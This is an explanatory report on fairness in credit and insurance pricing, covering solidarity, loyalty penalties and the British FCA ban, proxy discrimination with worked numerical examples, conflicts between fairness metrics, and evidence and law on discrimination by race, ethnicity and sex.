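Lending involves solidarity, even though borrowers don't think of themselves as insuring one another. People often default because they have fallen ill or lost their job, and a lender that puts a thousand borrowers in one price band spreads the cost of those misfortunes across all of them. Insurers do the same within each of their bands. *That's Not Fair*, a paper on fairness in insurance, accordingly describes solidarity and actuarial fairness as a duality, not as opposite ends of a scale. With finer data, lenders and insurers draw narrower bands,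 so people share risks with fewer others.

### Adding to past injustice

Hellman (2023), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, distinguishes two ways past injustice can affect a decision. It can make data inaccurate, in which case better data helps. It can also leave people with less wealth, worse health or fewer skills, and accurate data will then show real differences. A firm that acts on those differences may make the original injustice worse, even if its model is accurate. Hellman argues that if an action will compound an earlier injustice, that is a reason against it.

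The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Past injustice and future harm*, which summarises a talk by Hellman, gives the example of a lender that turns a woman down because her income is low, when it is low because employers pay women less. Suppose Nadia's hospital also underpays women, and she would otherwise earn $3,300 a month instead of $2,900. Her rent would then be just under 35% of her wages, and the lender's model would no longer add 0.25 to her score. Her predicted risk would be about 7% instead of 9%, and her interest rate about 15.3% instead of 16.4%. The hospital would therefore be underpaying her by $400 a month, and the lender would be charging her about one percentage point more interest as a result, even though its prediction is correct.

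The lender could object that it didn't set her wages. In a 2020 draft of the article, Hellman distinguishes a duty to compensate victims of injustice from a limit on how people today may treat them. Such a limit can apply to a lender that had no part in the original wrong.

It is harder to say how much weight the lender should give Hellman's principle. It offers a reason against an action, but other reasons can outweigh that one. If Nadia really has a 9% chance of defaulting, the lender's owners or its other borrowers have to pay for her cheaper loan, and some of those borrowers may have suffered injustice too. The lender also can't tell from a bank statement how much of anyone's low income is due to discrimination. The principle seems most useful to a legislature or regulator, which can look at the effects on whole groups and decide who should bear the cost.

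### Why do credit scores predict insurance claims?

By 2019, American policymakers had been arguing about credit-based insurance scores for more than 25 years. State regulators had conducted at least 17 major investigations, and Congress had held five hearings. Barbara Kiviat, a sociologist, studied the dispute in *The Moral Limits of Predictive Practices* (2019), using more than 6,600 pages of documents and 28 hours of recordings.

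Within a few years of the scores' introduction, statistical studies had convinced most regulators that the scores predicted claims. On the actuarial view, this was enough to justify using them, but regulators and legislators also wanted to know why they worked. Insurers thought this unreasonable. A lawyer for the insurer Allstate told Congress in 2003 that the company relied on the scores' predictive power, not on an explanation for it. Michael Miller, an actuary, told a Florida hearing in 2009 that no rating factor could meet such a demand, since even past accidents don't cause future ones.

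Most of the policymakers wanted a plausible explanation, rather than statistical proof of causation, so they could judge whether people with low scores deserved to pay more. Insurers suggested that careless people neglect both their bills and their driving. If so, a higher premium looks like the result of a customer's own behaviour.

Others suggested that money might explain the link between credit scores and insurance claims. Jay Bradford, the insurance commissioner of Arkansas, pointed out in 2009 that brokers advise better-off customers not to claim for a few hundred dollars of damage, whereas somebody on the minimum wage has to claim. People with little money are also more likely to have low credit scores. If this is why the scores work, they partly predict who will file a claim rather than who will crash. A witness at a House hearing in 2010 reported having seen no study showing that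 the scores predict accidents.

Both explanations fit the correlation, and an insurer's expected cost is the same whichever is true. Kiviat's study doesn't establish which is right, and both may be partly right. The study shows that people who accepted the statistics could still disagree about fairness because they disagreed about the cause. It draws on public hearings, so it is better evidence of the arguments people used than of their private motives.

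Many states responded by making exceptions. A model law, which 29 states adopted in whole or in part, lists "extraordinary life circumstances" such as serious illness, divorce, losing a job for at least three months, and military deployment. A customer whose score has fallen for one of these reasons can ask the insurer to disregard it. The law also limits how far a customer's score can fall from shopping around for a mortgage, which policymakers considered sensible. Kiviat calls this process "de-commensuration", because it separates people whom a single score had treated as alike.

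Exceptions work best for separate events that people can document. Someone who has lost their job can send the insurer a letter from their employer, but people can't document what growing up in a segregated neighbourhood did to their credit record. To help them, a state would probably have to ban the scores, and bans have been rare. When polls suggested in 2006 that Oregon voters would approve one, the industry spent $5 million on a campaign that won people over by arguing that those with good credit would have to subsidise those with bad credit. The same problem arises in the four-person pool. Many people might agree that Dan doesn't deserve to pay $800, but lowering his premium means raising Asha's, and she hasn't done anything wrong.

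More recent work includes causal reasoning in the definition of a fair price. Institut Louis Bachelier's *A three-pillar governance framework for fair insurance pricing* (2025) presents Charpentier, Côté and Côté's proposal to judge prices by actuarial fairness, solidarity and causation together.

### What do Americans think is fair to use?

In *Which Data Fairly Differentiate?*, Kiviat (2021) asked whether ordinary Americans make similar distinctions. The survey covered 1,095 adults, weighted to represent the national population. Each person rated how fair it would be for a car insurer, and for a lender, to use each of 16 kinds of data. Respondents read that the company's own statistical analysis had found that every item helped to predict claims or missed repayments.

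Respondents' answers depended heavily on the purpose. While 75% thought it fair for a car insurer to use speeding tickets, only 33% thought so for a lender. By contrast, 68% accepted the use of credit reports and scores in lending, but only 36% did in car insurance. About three quarters thought it unfair for a car insurer to use grocery purchases. Grocery purchases, browsing history and social media activity were rated among the least fair for both lenders and car insurers, alongside race and sex.

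People who thought it fair to use a piece of information usually said that it had a sensible connection to the outcome. Those who thought it unfair often said that it grouped together people who had behaved very differently. Half accepted a device that records how hard a person brakes and turns, but only about 30% accepted one that records when they drive. One respondent said that someone out at night might be working a late shift or dealing drugs, and that the two "shouldn't be judged on the same criteria". Frequent moves can result from unpaid rent or a better job, and respondents were evenly split on whether lenders could fairly use the number of addresses a person has had, with 36% calling it fair and 37% unfair.

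Kiviat's respondents had read that grocery purchases were predictive and still objected, which is evidence against the idea that people will accept any data once they know that it works. A survey can't settle what is fair, though, since majorities have approved of many unfair things. The respondents had also read nothing about who would gain or lose. They might have answered differently about lending if they had known that, as the Peruvian study suggests, data on retail purchases could help people without a credit history get a card.

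### Charging people for staying

The arguments for charging people what they are expected to cost can't justify charging them what they are willing to pay. If two customers have the same expected claims and an insurer charges one of them more because she is unlikely to leave, the extra charge doesn't cover any additional risk. It also doesn't protect the pool from adverse selection or give her a reason to drive more carefully.

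The most detailed public account of how firms do this is *General insurance pricing practices* (2019), by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the British regulator. It covers home and motor insurance, where firms start with a customer's expected claims, add their running costs, and then choose a profit margin. Only one firm in the FCA's sample applied the same margin to all its business. Most of the others used models trained on past quotes and renewals to predict how each customer would respond to a price.

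Two hypothetical customers, Ruth and Sam, would each cost an insurer £300 next year. Ruth has renewed without question for eight years, while Sam compares prices every spring. For each customer, the insurer multiplies the chance of renewal at a given price by the profit it would make at that price.

| Renewal price | Profit if they renew | Ruth renews | Expected profit from Ruth | Sam renews | Expected profit from Sam |
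|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £350 | £50 | 95% | £47.50 | 70% | £35 |
| £400 | £100 | 90% | £90 | 30% | £30 |
| £450 | £150 | 80% | £120 | 10% | £15 |

The most profitable of these three prices are £450 for Ruth and £350 for Sam. The insurer might also sell to new customers below cost, expecting to recover the loss by raising their premiums at each renewal. This is called price walking, and most firms in the sample did it.

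Firms' pricing models used anything from under 50 to more than 400 pieces of information. Some set the final price or the margin using a customer's type of web browser or the month they bought the policy. In home insurance, they could also use where people shopped and what else they bought. This is some of the clearest public evidence that shopping data has affected insurance prices, and it seems to have affected them partly by predicting loyalty as well as risk. The FCA doesn't say how many firms used shopping data, or whether any could see the individual items people bought.

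The FCA measured each customer's margin as the share of the premium left after expected claims. After allowing for other differences between customers, it found that margins for people who had stayed with their insurer for more than ten years were about 25 percentage points higher than for new customers in motor insurance, and 32 points higher in home insurance. For a home with expected claims of £160, a new customer on a 20% margin would pay £200, and a long-standing customer on a 52% margin would pay £333. In 2018, about six million policyholders paid high prices, and they would have saved a total of £1.2 billion if they had paid the average for their risk.

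Ruth's renewals are poor evidence that she accepts the price if she believes she is getting a good deal. The FCA found that the people with the highest margins tended to know the least about how insurers set prices. Home insurance customers who seemed unaware of these practices paid margins 6 points higher than the rest, though in motor insurance the difference was only 1 point. An insurer could reply that Ruth has chosen to pay more to avoid the trouble of switching, or for a brand she trusts. The FCA did find that some home insurance customers were willing to pay more for a familiar name, but it found no link between people's margins and how much trouble they thought it would be to search and switch.

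A better reply is that much of Ruth's money went to other customers. The FCA found no evidence that insurers' profits were excessive. On average, they made only £8 a year from underwriting a home policy and £2 from a motor policy, before income from sources such as add-ons and instalment plans. The high margins on loyal customers paid for the discounts that attracted new ones. As in the pool of four, the pricing model mostly moved money from one customer to another. But it also created waste, because Sam had to shop around every year and firms spent a lot to win customers from one another. The FCA estimated that attracting new business cost £2.3 billion a year.

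The public seems to hold conflicting views about charging loyal customers more. In the FCA's survey, 87% of home insurance customers thought it unfair for someone who had stayed five years to pay more than a similar new customer. Yet about 80% thought it fair that people who shop around save money, which is nearly the same practice.

### The British ban and its results

Since 1 January 2022, the FCA has barred British home and motor insurers from quoting a renewing customer more than they would quote an equivalent new one. The rule doesn't cap margins, so an insurer can still charge Ruth £450, but only if it would charge the same to a new customer like her, who would probably go elsewhere. The FCA first estimated that customers would save £3.7 billion over ten years, then raised this to £4.2 billion after finding an error in its code.

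Chan, Maxwell and colleagues (2025), who all work at the FCA, assess the regulator's own policy in *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies*. Before the remedies, existing home insurance customers paid an average of £95.38 more than new ones, and afterwards they paid £49.17 more. In motor insurance, existing customers paid £20.76 less than new ones before the remedies and £109.19 less afterwards. Chan and colleagues regard the wider motor gap as a success, because long-standing motor customers are much lower risks on average and had been paying too much.

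These before-and-after figures include the effects of inflation and other changes, so the researchers also estimated the effect of the reforms alone. They calculated that motor premiums fell by £6.63 per policy, which would save customers about £1.6 billion over ten years (range £163 million to £3.0 billion). The original forecast was £2.5 billion. In home insurance, where loyal customers had faced the largest mark-ups, they found no statistically significant effect on prices. The evidence that the ban changed who pays is therefore stronger than the evidence that it made home insurance cheaper overall.

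Insurers could also have responded by selling worse policies. Chan and colleagues found that average claims payouts were stable and cover limits rose, but motor customers had to pay more of each claim themselves. They reached no overall conclusion about quality. Fairer Finance, a British consumer group, called it strange that the regulator had distanced itself from the idea that the ban led firms to remove features from policies. The group noted that the evaluation cites research showing that the number of basic "essentials" policies had tripled.

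### Price optimisation in American states

American regulators objected to price optimisation using an existing standard, which insurers had used to defend credit scores. It requires differences in premiums to reflect differences in expected losses and expenses, so an insurer can't charge a customer more because she is unlikely to leave.

Maryland's insurance regulator told companies to stop the practice in 2014, and California, Ohio, Florida and several other states issued similar notices over the next few years. In 2015 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which represents state regulators, published a white paper recommending that customers with the same risk not pay different premiums because of how likely they are to shop around or complain.

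These rules can be hard to enforce because insurers have legitimate reasons to charge something other than the predicted cost. When a new model would double a customer's premium, for example, an insurer may spread the increase over several years. The Markup reported in 2020 on a plan that Allstate had filed in Maryland in 2013. Based on the company's new risk model, some drivers were paying hundreds of dollars too much, but Allstate proposed to cut their premiums by no more than 0.5%, while raising premiums by up to 20% for some of the customers who paid the most. Maryland rejected the plan.

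Lenders face no general rule of this kind, though other laws limit what they can charge. If Nadia's transactions suggest that she needs the money quickly and won't compare offers, a lender could raise her rate for that reason. She would find it very hard to tell this increase from a charge for risk, and laws that only require sellers to disclose personalised prices wouldn't prevent it.

### Can it help poorer customers?

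Economists often defend willingness-to-pay pricing by arguing that it can make things affordable for people with less money. Suppose a policy costs an insurer £300. One customer would pay up to £500 for it, and a poorer one up to £340. If the insurer has to charge both the same price, it makes £200 by charging £500 and selling only to the first customer, but just £80 by charging £340 and selling to both. So it charges £500, and the poorer customer goes without. If it can charge them different prices, it will sell to both.

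Some evidence suggests that personalised prices can benefit many buyers. *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (Dubé and Misra, 2023) used a pricing experiment at an online recruitment company to estimate the effect of charging each business that advertised jobs a different price. Buyers as a whole would be worse off, but more than 60% of them would pay less than at the most profitable single price. These buyers were businesses, though, so the study doesn't show that poor households would gain.

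Households can gain only if the people who will accept a high price are mostly those who can afford it. Insurance customers may accept a high price because they have no internet access, aren't confident with money, or trust their insurer to treat them fairly. The FCA compared customers' incomes with the margins they paid and found no evidence that the pricing practices helped people on low incomes to get cover. For combined buildings and contents insurance, people with incomes below £30,000 paid higher margins than those who earned more.

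The FCA's comparison included only people who already had insurance, so it can't show how many of them would have gone uninsured at a uniform price, or what happened to people without a policy. In separate government survey data, 16% of people wanted contents insurance but believed they couldn't afford it, and about three quarters of that group couldn't save £10 a week. An insurer that wanted to reach them could offer a discount based on low income without predicting who will fail to notice a price rise.

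## How does a model discriminate when it never sees race, sex or disability?

An insurer that charges every customer their predicted cost can discriminate by race, sex or disability even if its model never receives them. If people with a protected characteristic cost more on average, a model trained without that characteristic will give extra weight to any permitted variable that correlates with it. Such a variable is a proxy, and it can enter the model without anybody intending it or noticing.

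### Two shops

Suppose an insurer has two equally large groups of customers. Each customer in group 0 costs the insurer $100 a year, and each customer in group 1 costs $200. Half of all customers use shop A and the other half use shop B, but group 1 makes up 80% of those who use A and 20% of those who use B. The choice of shop has no effect on what a customer costs.

The insurer isn't allowed to use a customer's group, so it trains its model on which shop the customer uses. Customers of shop A cost an average of 0.8 × $200 + 0.2 × $100 = $180 and customers of shop B cost an average of $120, so the insurer charges them those amounts.

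| Customers (out of 100) | Actual cost | Price based on shop | Price after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0, shop A (10) | $100 | $180 | $150 |
| Group 0, shop B (40) | $100 | $120 | $150 |
| Group 1, shop A (40) | $200 | $180 | $150 |
| Group 1, shop B (10) | $200 | $120 | $150 |

On average, group 1 pays $168 and group 0 pays $132. If the insurer checked its predictions against the claims from each shop's customers, they would match exactly. Yet the $60 price difference between the shops' customers comes entirely from who uses each shop. The ten members of group 0 who use shop A do worst, paying $80 more than they cost the insurer because most of A's other customers belong to group 1.

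The simplest remedy is to delete the shop from the data. That works here because the shop has no effect of its own, but many variables both affect costs and act as proxies. Diabetes, for example, directly raises the cost of health insurance and is also more common in some ethnic groups. Deleting variables is also impractical with bank data, because features that are individually only weakly related to sex can together reveal it, as the British open banking study found, and because a transaction foundation model has no column to delete.

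### Averaging over everyone

The actuarial researchers Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing*, proposed a correction that keeps the variable but stops it acting as a proxy. The insurer first trains a model with the protected characteristic included, which gives a separate cost for each group at each shop. It then averages those costs, using each group's share of all customers. If x is the permitted information, such as the shop, and d is the group, the two prices are

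**uncorrected price(x) = sum over d of cost(x, d) × share of group d among customers with x**

**corrected price(x) = sum over d of cost(x, d) × share of group d among all customers**

Only the last term differs. The corrected price is 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $200 = $150 at both shops.

When a variable does affect costs, the correction keeps that effect. In an illustrative example by Lindholm and colleagues, women make more health insurance claims than men, and 85% of smokers are women, compared with 30% of non-smokers. A model that ignores sex predicts 0.229 claims a year for a smoker and 0.176 for a non-smoker. After the correction, the figures are 0.200 and 0.184. Smoking still raises the price, but by less than a third as much, because most of the original difference arose from the higher share of women among smokers. If smokers had instead been more likely than non-smokers to be men, men's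 lower claims would have offset part of the effect of smoking, and the correction would have raised smokers' prices.

The correction violates actuarial fairness, because group 0 now pays $150 for cover that costs $100. But group 0 was already paying $132 on average under the model based on shops, and only a price based openly on group would bring that down to $100. The correction moves another $18 per person from group 0 to the other group. If rivals don't have to make the same correction, they can offer group 0 a lower price, and the insurer then has an adverse selection problem. The corrected prices can also fail to match total claims. In the smoking example, they would bring in about 1% less than the claims, so the insurer would have to adjust them.

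The method also requires the insurer to know the protected characteristics of the customers in its training data, though it doesn't need to ask for them when quoting a new customer. The method removes proxies but not every difference between groups. If diabetes raises costs and one ethnic group has more of it, that group will still pay more on average. Lindholm and colleagues treat this as a separate question, and state that their method is not meant to correct for past or present injustice.

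### When the records are wrong

A model can also treat a group badly because the outcomes in its training data are biased. Suppose a lender has 100 borrowers in each of two districts, and ten in each fall behind. In the first district only, staff phone the ten and agree new payment plans with five of them before anyone records a default. The data will show five defaults in the first district and ten in the second, so the model will learn that the second is twice as risky. The correction for proxies wouldn't help, because it would use the same misleading records. The lender would have to change how it treats late payers, or what it counts as a default.

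Unequal accuracy between groups, as with thin credit files, is a separate problem from proxies. More or better data can help a model tell a group's members apart, but it doesn't make a proxy harmless. Inaccuracy can also undermine attempts to correct for a proxy, since an insurer with few customers from a group can't estimate that group's costs well.

### Three measures of fairness

Researchers have proposed many statistical tests for whether a model treats groups fairly, and three come up constantly. A lender has equal approval rates if it approves the same share of each group. It has equal error rates if it refuses the same share of each group's good borrowers and approves the same share of each group's future defaulters. Its model is calibrated if predicted risks match actual default rates in each group, so that among people with a predicted risk of 10%, 10% of each group default.

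Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a loan. The model estimates each applicant's risk of default at either 10% or 50%, and these estimates are correct on average in both groups. The lender approves only the applicants with an estimated risk of 10%.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with a 10% risk | 80 | 40 |
| Applicants with a 50% risk | 20 | 60 |
| Would default if approved | 18 | 34 |
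| Approval rate | 80% | 40% |
| Good borrowers refused | 10 of 82 (12%) | 30 of 66 (45%) |
| Future defaulters approved | 8 of 18 (44%) | 4 of 34 (12%) |

The predictions are calibrated, but the approval rates and both error rates differ widely. If the lender instead approved 60% of each group, it would turn away 20 people from group 0 with a 10% risk of default and accept 20 from group 1 with a 50% risk. It would still make 120 loans, but 20 would default instead of 12, and ten more people in group 1 would have debts they couldn't repay.

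Or the lender could refuse fewer good borrowers in group 1. If it approved 44 of the 60 people with a 50% risk, it would refuse only 8 of the group's 66 good borrowers, or 12%, the same as in group 0. But it would then approve 26 of the group's 34 future defaulters, or 76%, compared with 44% in group 0.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2017) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that this kind of conflict is unavoidable. Suppose that the average score is a among people who will repay and b among people who will default, and that a and b are the same in both groups. If a share p of a group defaults, calibration means that the group's average score is also p, so

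**p = (1 − p) × a + p × b**

For any given a and b, only one value of p satisfies this equation, unless a is 0 and b is 1. So either both groups have the same default rate, or the scores predict perfectly. More data can't solve the problem unless it makes the predictions perfect.

A lender or a legislature therefore has to decide which measure matters most. Calibration seems most relevant to prices, because without it a firm overcharges one group relative to the cost of serving it. A careful borrower who was refused has more reason to care about error rates. The case for equal approval rates is strongest when the default records are biased, or when the difference in default rates comes from an injustice that lenders shouldn't compound.

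Avoiding proxies is a separate aim from all three. The corrected price of $150 in the shop example is the same on average for both groups, but it isn't calibrated, since one group costs $100 and the other $200. In another example, from *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022) found that a price with no proxy problem failed all three of the most popular tests of group fairness. They called the result puzzling and asked other researchers for feedback.

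### American evidence on mortgages and car insurance

Differences in price between groups are fairly easy to find. It is much harder to show that they don't reflect differences in cost.

*Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022) uses an unusually good test for discrimination in American mortgages. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies, guarantee many mortgages against default. They charge the lender a fee based on a published grid of credit scores and loan sizes relative to the value of the home. Two borrowers in the same cell of the grid therefore pose practically the same credit risk to the lender, so default risk can't explain why one pays a higher interest rate. Black and Latino borrowers did pay more. Including loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration, another government programme, the paper estimates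 the extra interest at over $450 million a year.

Lenders that took applications online and used algorithms had similar gaps on the loans guaranteed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Automation didn't remove the gaps, though it may not have caused them. Lenders might charge more where they face less competition or where borrowers are less likely to shop around, which would be a form of willingness-to-pay pricing.

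The interest rate is only part of the price of an American mortgage, because borrowers can pay an upfront charge, known as points, to get a lower rate. In *Do Minorities Pay More for Mortgages?*, Bhutta and Hizmo (2021) studied rates, points and fees for FHA-insured loans. They too found higher rates for minority borrowers, but differences in points offset them. Lenders offered everyone the same combinations of rates and points, and minority borrowers tended to choose higher rates and pay less upfront. This seriously challenges the estimate for FHA loans and is a reason to be cautious about any study based only on interest rates.

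For car insurance, the main American study is still the FTC's *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007), which Congress ordered. It used policies from five insurers that together had 27% of the market in 2000. Adding credit-based insurance scores to the agency's model of claims raised the average predicted risk by 10% for African Americans and 4.2% for Hispanics, and lowered it by 1.6% for non-Hispanic whites and 4.9% for Asians.

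To measure how much of this came from the scores acting as a proxy, the agency added race, ethnicity and neighbourhood income to the model. This reduced the scores' role as a proxy for them, much as in the first step of Lindholm and colleagues' method. The increases shrank only slightly, to 8.9% for African Americans and 3.5% for Hispanics, so by this measure the proxy effect was 1.1 and 0.7 percentage points respectively. Within each group, people with lower scores also had higher predicted claims, which wouldn't happen if the scores predicted claims only by standing in for race.

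Consumer and civil rights groups were not persuaded. In a statement published by the Consumer Federation of America (2007), Chi Chi Wu of the National Consumer Law Center accused the agency of downplaying its own findings about race. The two sides disagreed mainly about which of the numbers mattered. A small proxy effect is a reason to reject the claim that the scores simply stand in for race, but people can still object to African Americans facing a 10% increase for any reason, especially since the agency couldn't explain why the scores predict claims. The data was also a subset of records collected for an earlier study that insurance trade associations had commissioned, and it is now about 25 years old.

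### Car insurance and ethnicity in Britain

In Britain, the charity Citizens Advice reported in 2022 that, among 18,000 people who had come to it for help with debt, people of colour paid £250 a year more for car insurance than white people. It also commissioned 649 mystery shopping exercises, using six invented customers and eight postcodes. The quotes were at least £280 higher in postcodes where more than half of the residents were people of colour. Everyone in those postcodes faced the higher prices, whatever their ethnicity, as with the members of group 0 who use shop A.

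The charity found that crime, deprivation, road accidents and population density could not account for the difference. But eight postcodes are very few for separating the effects of four factors, and neither part of the research included data on claims. BBC Verify later collected quotes for otherwise identical drivers at 6,000 addresses. Insurance Post's *Exploring the ethnicity penalty in insurance* reports that the quotes were a third higher in some of the English areas with the largest minority ethnic populations.

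The FCA has data that outsiders lack. In December 2025 it published *Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity in England and Wales*, a study of 6.1 million policies by its staff Barakov, Barrett and colleagues. They had no record of policyholders' ethnicity, so they used the census to find the share of minority ethnic residents in each small area of about 1,000 to 3,000 people. Premiums were much higher in areas where that share was large. In Luton, where the share was 43%, the difference was almost £300.

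Most of the difference disappeared when they allowed for each policy's expected claims cost, the driver's age, whether the area was rural or urban, and details of the policy. In Luton, only £28 of an average premium of £627 remained unexplained, and in Ipswich, where 6% of residents were from ethnic minorities, only £4 of £356. They couldn't identify the cause of what remained, but suggested it might be overheads, or extra charges where insurers had too little data to be sure of the risk.

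This is good evidence that insurers don't add a large extra margin in diverse areas. It is much weaker evidence that ethnicity has no influence on the price, because the expected claims costs came from the insurers' own models. In the shop example, the model's expected cost is $180 for shop A and $120 for shop B, and the premiums match. Comparing premiums after allowing for expected cost would therefore show no difference, even though the shop is purely a proxy.

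Barakov and colleagues checked the expected costs against actual claims and found broadly the same pattern, although 53% of the actual claims values were missing or zero. But actual claims in the shop example also average $180 and $120. An area can also affect claims directly, for example through traffic or car theft, and an insurer can reasonably charge for that. To separate the effect of area from that of ethnicity, researchers would need to compare claims by people of the same ethnicity in different areas. This requires each policyholder's ethnicity, which insurers told the FCA they don't collect.

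### Looking for an equally good model

A firm that finds a large gap between groups may not have to choose between accuracy and fairness. Two models can each correctly predict the outcomes of 900 of 1,000 past borrowers but get a different 100 wrong. If the first model's mistakes fall mostly on women and the second's don't, the lender loses no accuracy by choosing the second. American lawyers call such a model a less discriminatory alternative, and a firm can sometimes be liable under discrimination law for failing to adopt one.

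According to *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), less discriminatory alternatives exist in nearly all cases where an algorithm has a disparate impact. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas make a similar claim in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024). They calculated which combinations of accuracy and disparity are possible for a given population, and found that a model with less disparity exists in most reasonable settings. Finding the best one is computationally intractable in general, but they argue that this is unlikely to stop firms from finding a better one in practice.

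Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, tested the easiest way to search for a less discriminatory model, which is to retrain the same type of model with different random choices, such as which records go into the training set. They trained about four million models on public data about income, employment and mortgages. The gap in approval rates between groups often varied by about 20% from the best model to the worst, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5%. After about 60 models, each new one reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percent. Training all four million cost an estimated $165 in computing, so cost is a weak reason for a lender not to run this kind of search.

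These results probably overstate what a large lender would find. Each model used samples of 3,000 records, and Hays and colleagues expect models trained on more data to differ less. The 20% is also the gap between the extremes, so a firm whose current model is about average has less to gain. An insurer may also have less room to improve than a lender, because a small change in a score can turn a refusal into an approval for someone near the cut-off but will change a premium by only a few dollars.

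In 2007 the FTC tried to build an insurance score that narrowed the differences between groups and still predicted claims well. It tried controlling for race, ethnicity and income, using only white customers' data to build the score, and giving less weight to the variables that differed most between groups. None of these methods achieved both goals, though the agency said this didn't prove such a score was impossible.

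A rival model can also look better than it is. Laufer and colleagues describe one that approves everyone in the old data who repaid, and everyone who has applied since. It is perfectly accurate on the old data and has no gap in approval rates between groups of new applicants, but no lender could use it. The usual safeguard is to test a model on records not used to build it, but there may be none left by the time of a lawsuit. The lender also can't say whether the people it refused would have repaid. Laufer and colleagues conclude that courts can't rely on the measurements alone and will have to consider whether an alternative is reasonable.

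There is also no agreement on how much accuracy a firm should give up. According to *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025), few institutions apply rigid rules, but some accept an alternative within one or two percentage points of the original model on a measure such as accuracy. In FinRegLab's sample, about 2.25% of borrowers defaulted, so a model that predicted no defaults would be about 97.75% accurate, and a two-point margin could allow a nearly useless model. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which an alternative must be at least as accurate for both groups and at least as fair, and better on one of these counts. The paper turns this definition into a statistical test of whether such an alternative exists.

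### Testing without asking

All of these methods require data on who belongs to which group. American mortgage lenders have to ask applicants about race and sex, but other American lenders generally may not, and British car insurers choose not to. A firm that protects its customers' privacy by never recording their ethnicity also makes it very hard for anyone, including the firm, to check whether it treats them fairly.

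A common way around this is to estimate race from a person's surname and address. Suppose that half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white. One of them lives in a neighbourhood that is home to 1 in every 10,000 Black Americans and 4 in every 10,000 white Americans. Given the address, they are four times as likely to be white as Black, so the estimated chance that they are Black falls from 50% to 20%. The standard method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, does this calculation for several racial and ethnic groups at once.

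The estimates are inaccurate for many people. Black and white Americans share a lot of surnames, people change their names when they marry, and an address is weak evidence of race in a mixed neighbourhood. The method also doesn't work for disability, because disabled people have no typical surnames.

Mistakes in classifying applicants by race can make a gap look smaller. Suppose a lender approves 80% of white applicants and 60% of Black applicants, the two groups are the same size, and the method assigns a random fifth of each to the wrong group. The measured approval rates will be 76% and 64%, so a 20-point gap will look like 12 points. But the mistakes aren't usually random. If a firm counts someone as Black only when the estimated probability is above 80%, it will mostly pick people from heavily segregated neighbourhoods, who may have lower approval rates because they are poorer than other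 Black applicants. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fairness Under Unawareness* that such a threshold can exaggerate the gap, and found that it did so in mortgage data.

The alternative is to let firms hold the real information under strict conditions. European privacy law gives special protection to data on ethnicity and health, but not to data on sex or age. The EU's AI Act of 2024 allowed developers of "high-risk" systems, which include credit scoring, to use specially protected data to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, extends this permission to companies that use high-risk systems and to those that develop or use other AI models. Banks that buy their credit scores from another company can now use protected data for this purpose, and so can car insurers.

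The firm may use the data only if this is strictly necessary and it cannot correct the bias with other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records. It must pseudonymise the data, control and document who sees it, and delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends. The EU's data protection authorities had asked in January for clear limits and robust safeguards, according to the National Law Review.

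Some of these safeguards make testing harder. The firm may not give any other party access to the data, which seems to rule out handing it to an independent auditor or pooling it with other lenders to study a small group. If the firm deletes the data after fixing one model, it may have to collect it again to test the next. The extension also doesn't require firms to test, so a firm that would rather not know whether its model discriminates can carry on as before. Even with permission to use the data, a lender still has to ask its customers for it, and those with the most reason to fear discrimination may be the least willing to answer.

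Statistical methods can reduce what people have to reveal. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) adapts Lindholm and colleagues' approach for insurers that hold only a privacy-protected version of the characteristic. The classic way to produce one is randomised response. Each customer's device reports the true answer to a question such as "Are you disabled?" with a probability of 75%, and the opposite answer otherwise. If 10% of customers are disabled, about 30% of the reported answers will be yes. The insurer can calculate the 10% from the 30%, but only a quarter of the customers reported as disabled actually are, so no single report reveals much. The differential privacy parameter, epsilon, is about 1.1.

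As with other forms of differential privacy, the noise matters most for small groups. With 10,000 reports, the insurer's estimate would probably fall between 8% and 12%. With 400, it could easily fall between 1% and 19%, so the insurer would struggle to tell whether it was overcharging disabled customers in a small town.

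## Which data and which outcomes does the law put off limits?

Legislatures can try to prevent this kind of discrimination in two main ways. They can ban firms from using certain inputs, such as a person's sex or credit file. Or they can regulate outcomes, letting firms choose their data but requiring them to justify results that disproportionately harm a protected group.

An input ban is easier to check than an outcome test, because a regulator can look for the banned variable. But the ban doesn't stop a model from using proxies for that variable, and bank transactions contain many of them. An outcome test can catch a proxy that nobody has identified, but it requires data on who belongs to which group, and somebody has to decide when a difference in outcomes between groups is justified.

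### Sex and insurance premiums in Europe

An EU directive of 2004 barred insurers from charging men and women different premiums, but it let member states exempt insurers whose statistics showed that sex affected the risk. Test-Achats, a Belgian consumer association, challenged the exemption. In March 2011 the Court of Justice struck it down with effect from 21 December 2012, because an exemption with no end date worked against the directive's aim of equal treatment. The actuarial defence, which rests on accurate prediction, failed even though the judges didn't say that the statistics were wrong.

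The ruling covers sex itself but not every factor that correlates with it. The European Commission said in guidelines later that year that insurers could still charge more for cars with large engines, even if men drive more of them.

The Guardian reported in 2017 that the average gap between what men and women in Britain paid for car insurance had grown from under £30 to about £100 since the ban, based on figures from the price comparison site Confused.com. That doesn't prove that insurers evaded the ruling, because men may drive further or choose more expensive cars, and insurers may charge for both. Stephen McDonald of Newcastle University ran a better test in 2015, comparing quotes for drivers with different jobs. He found some evidence that insurers had begun to charge young drivers more if they had jobs done mostly by men.

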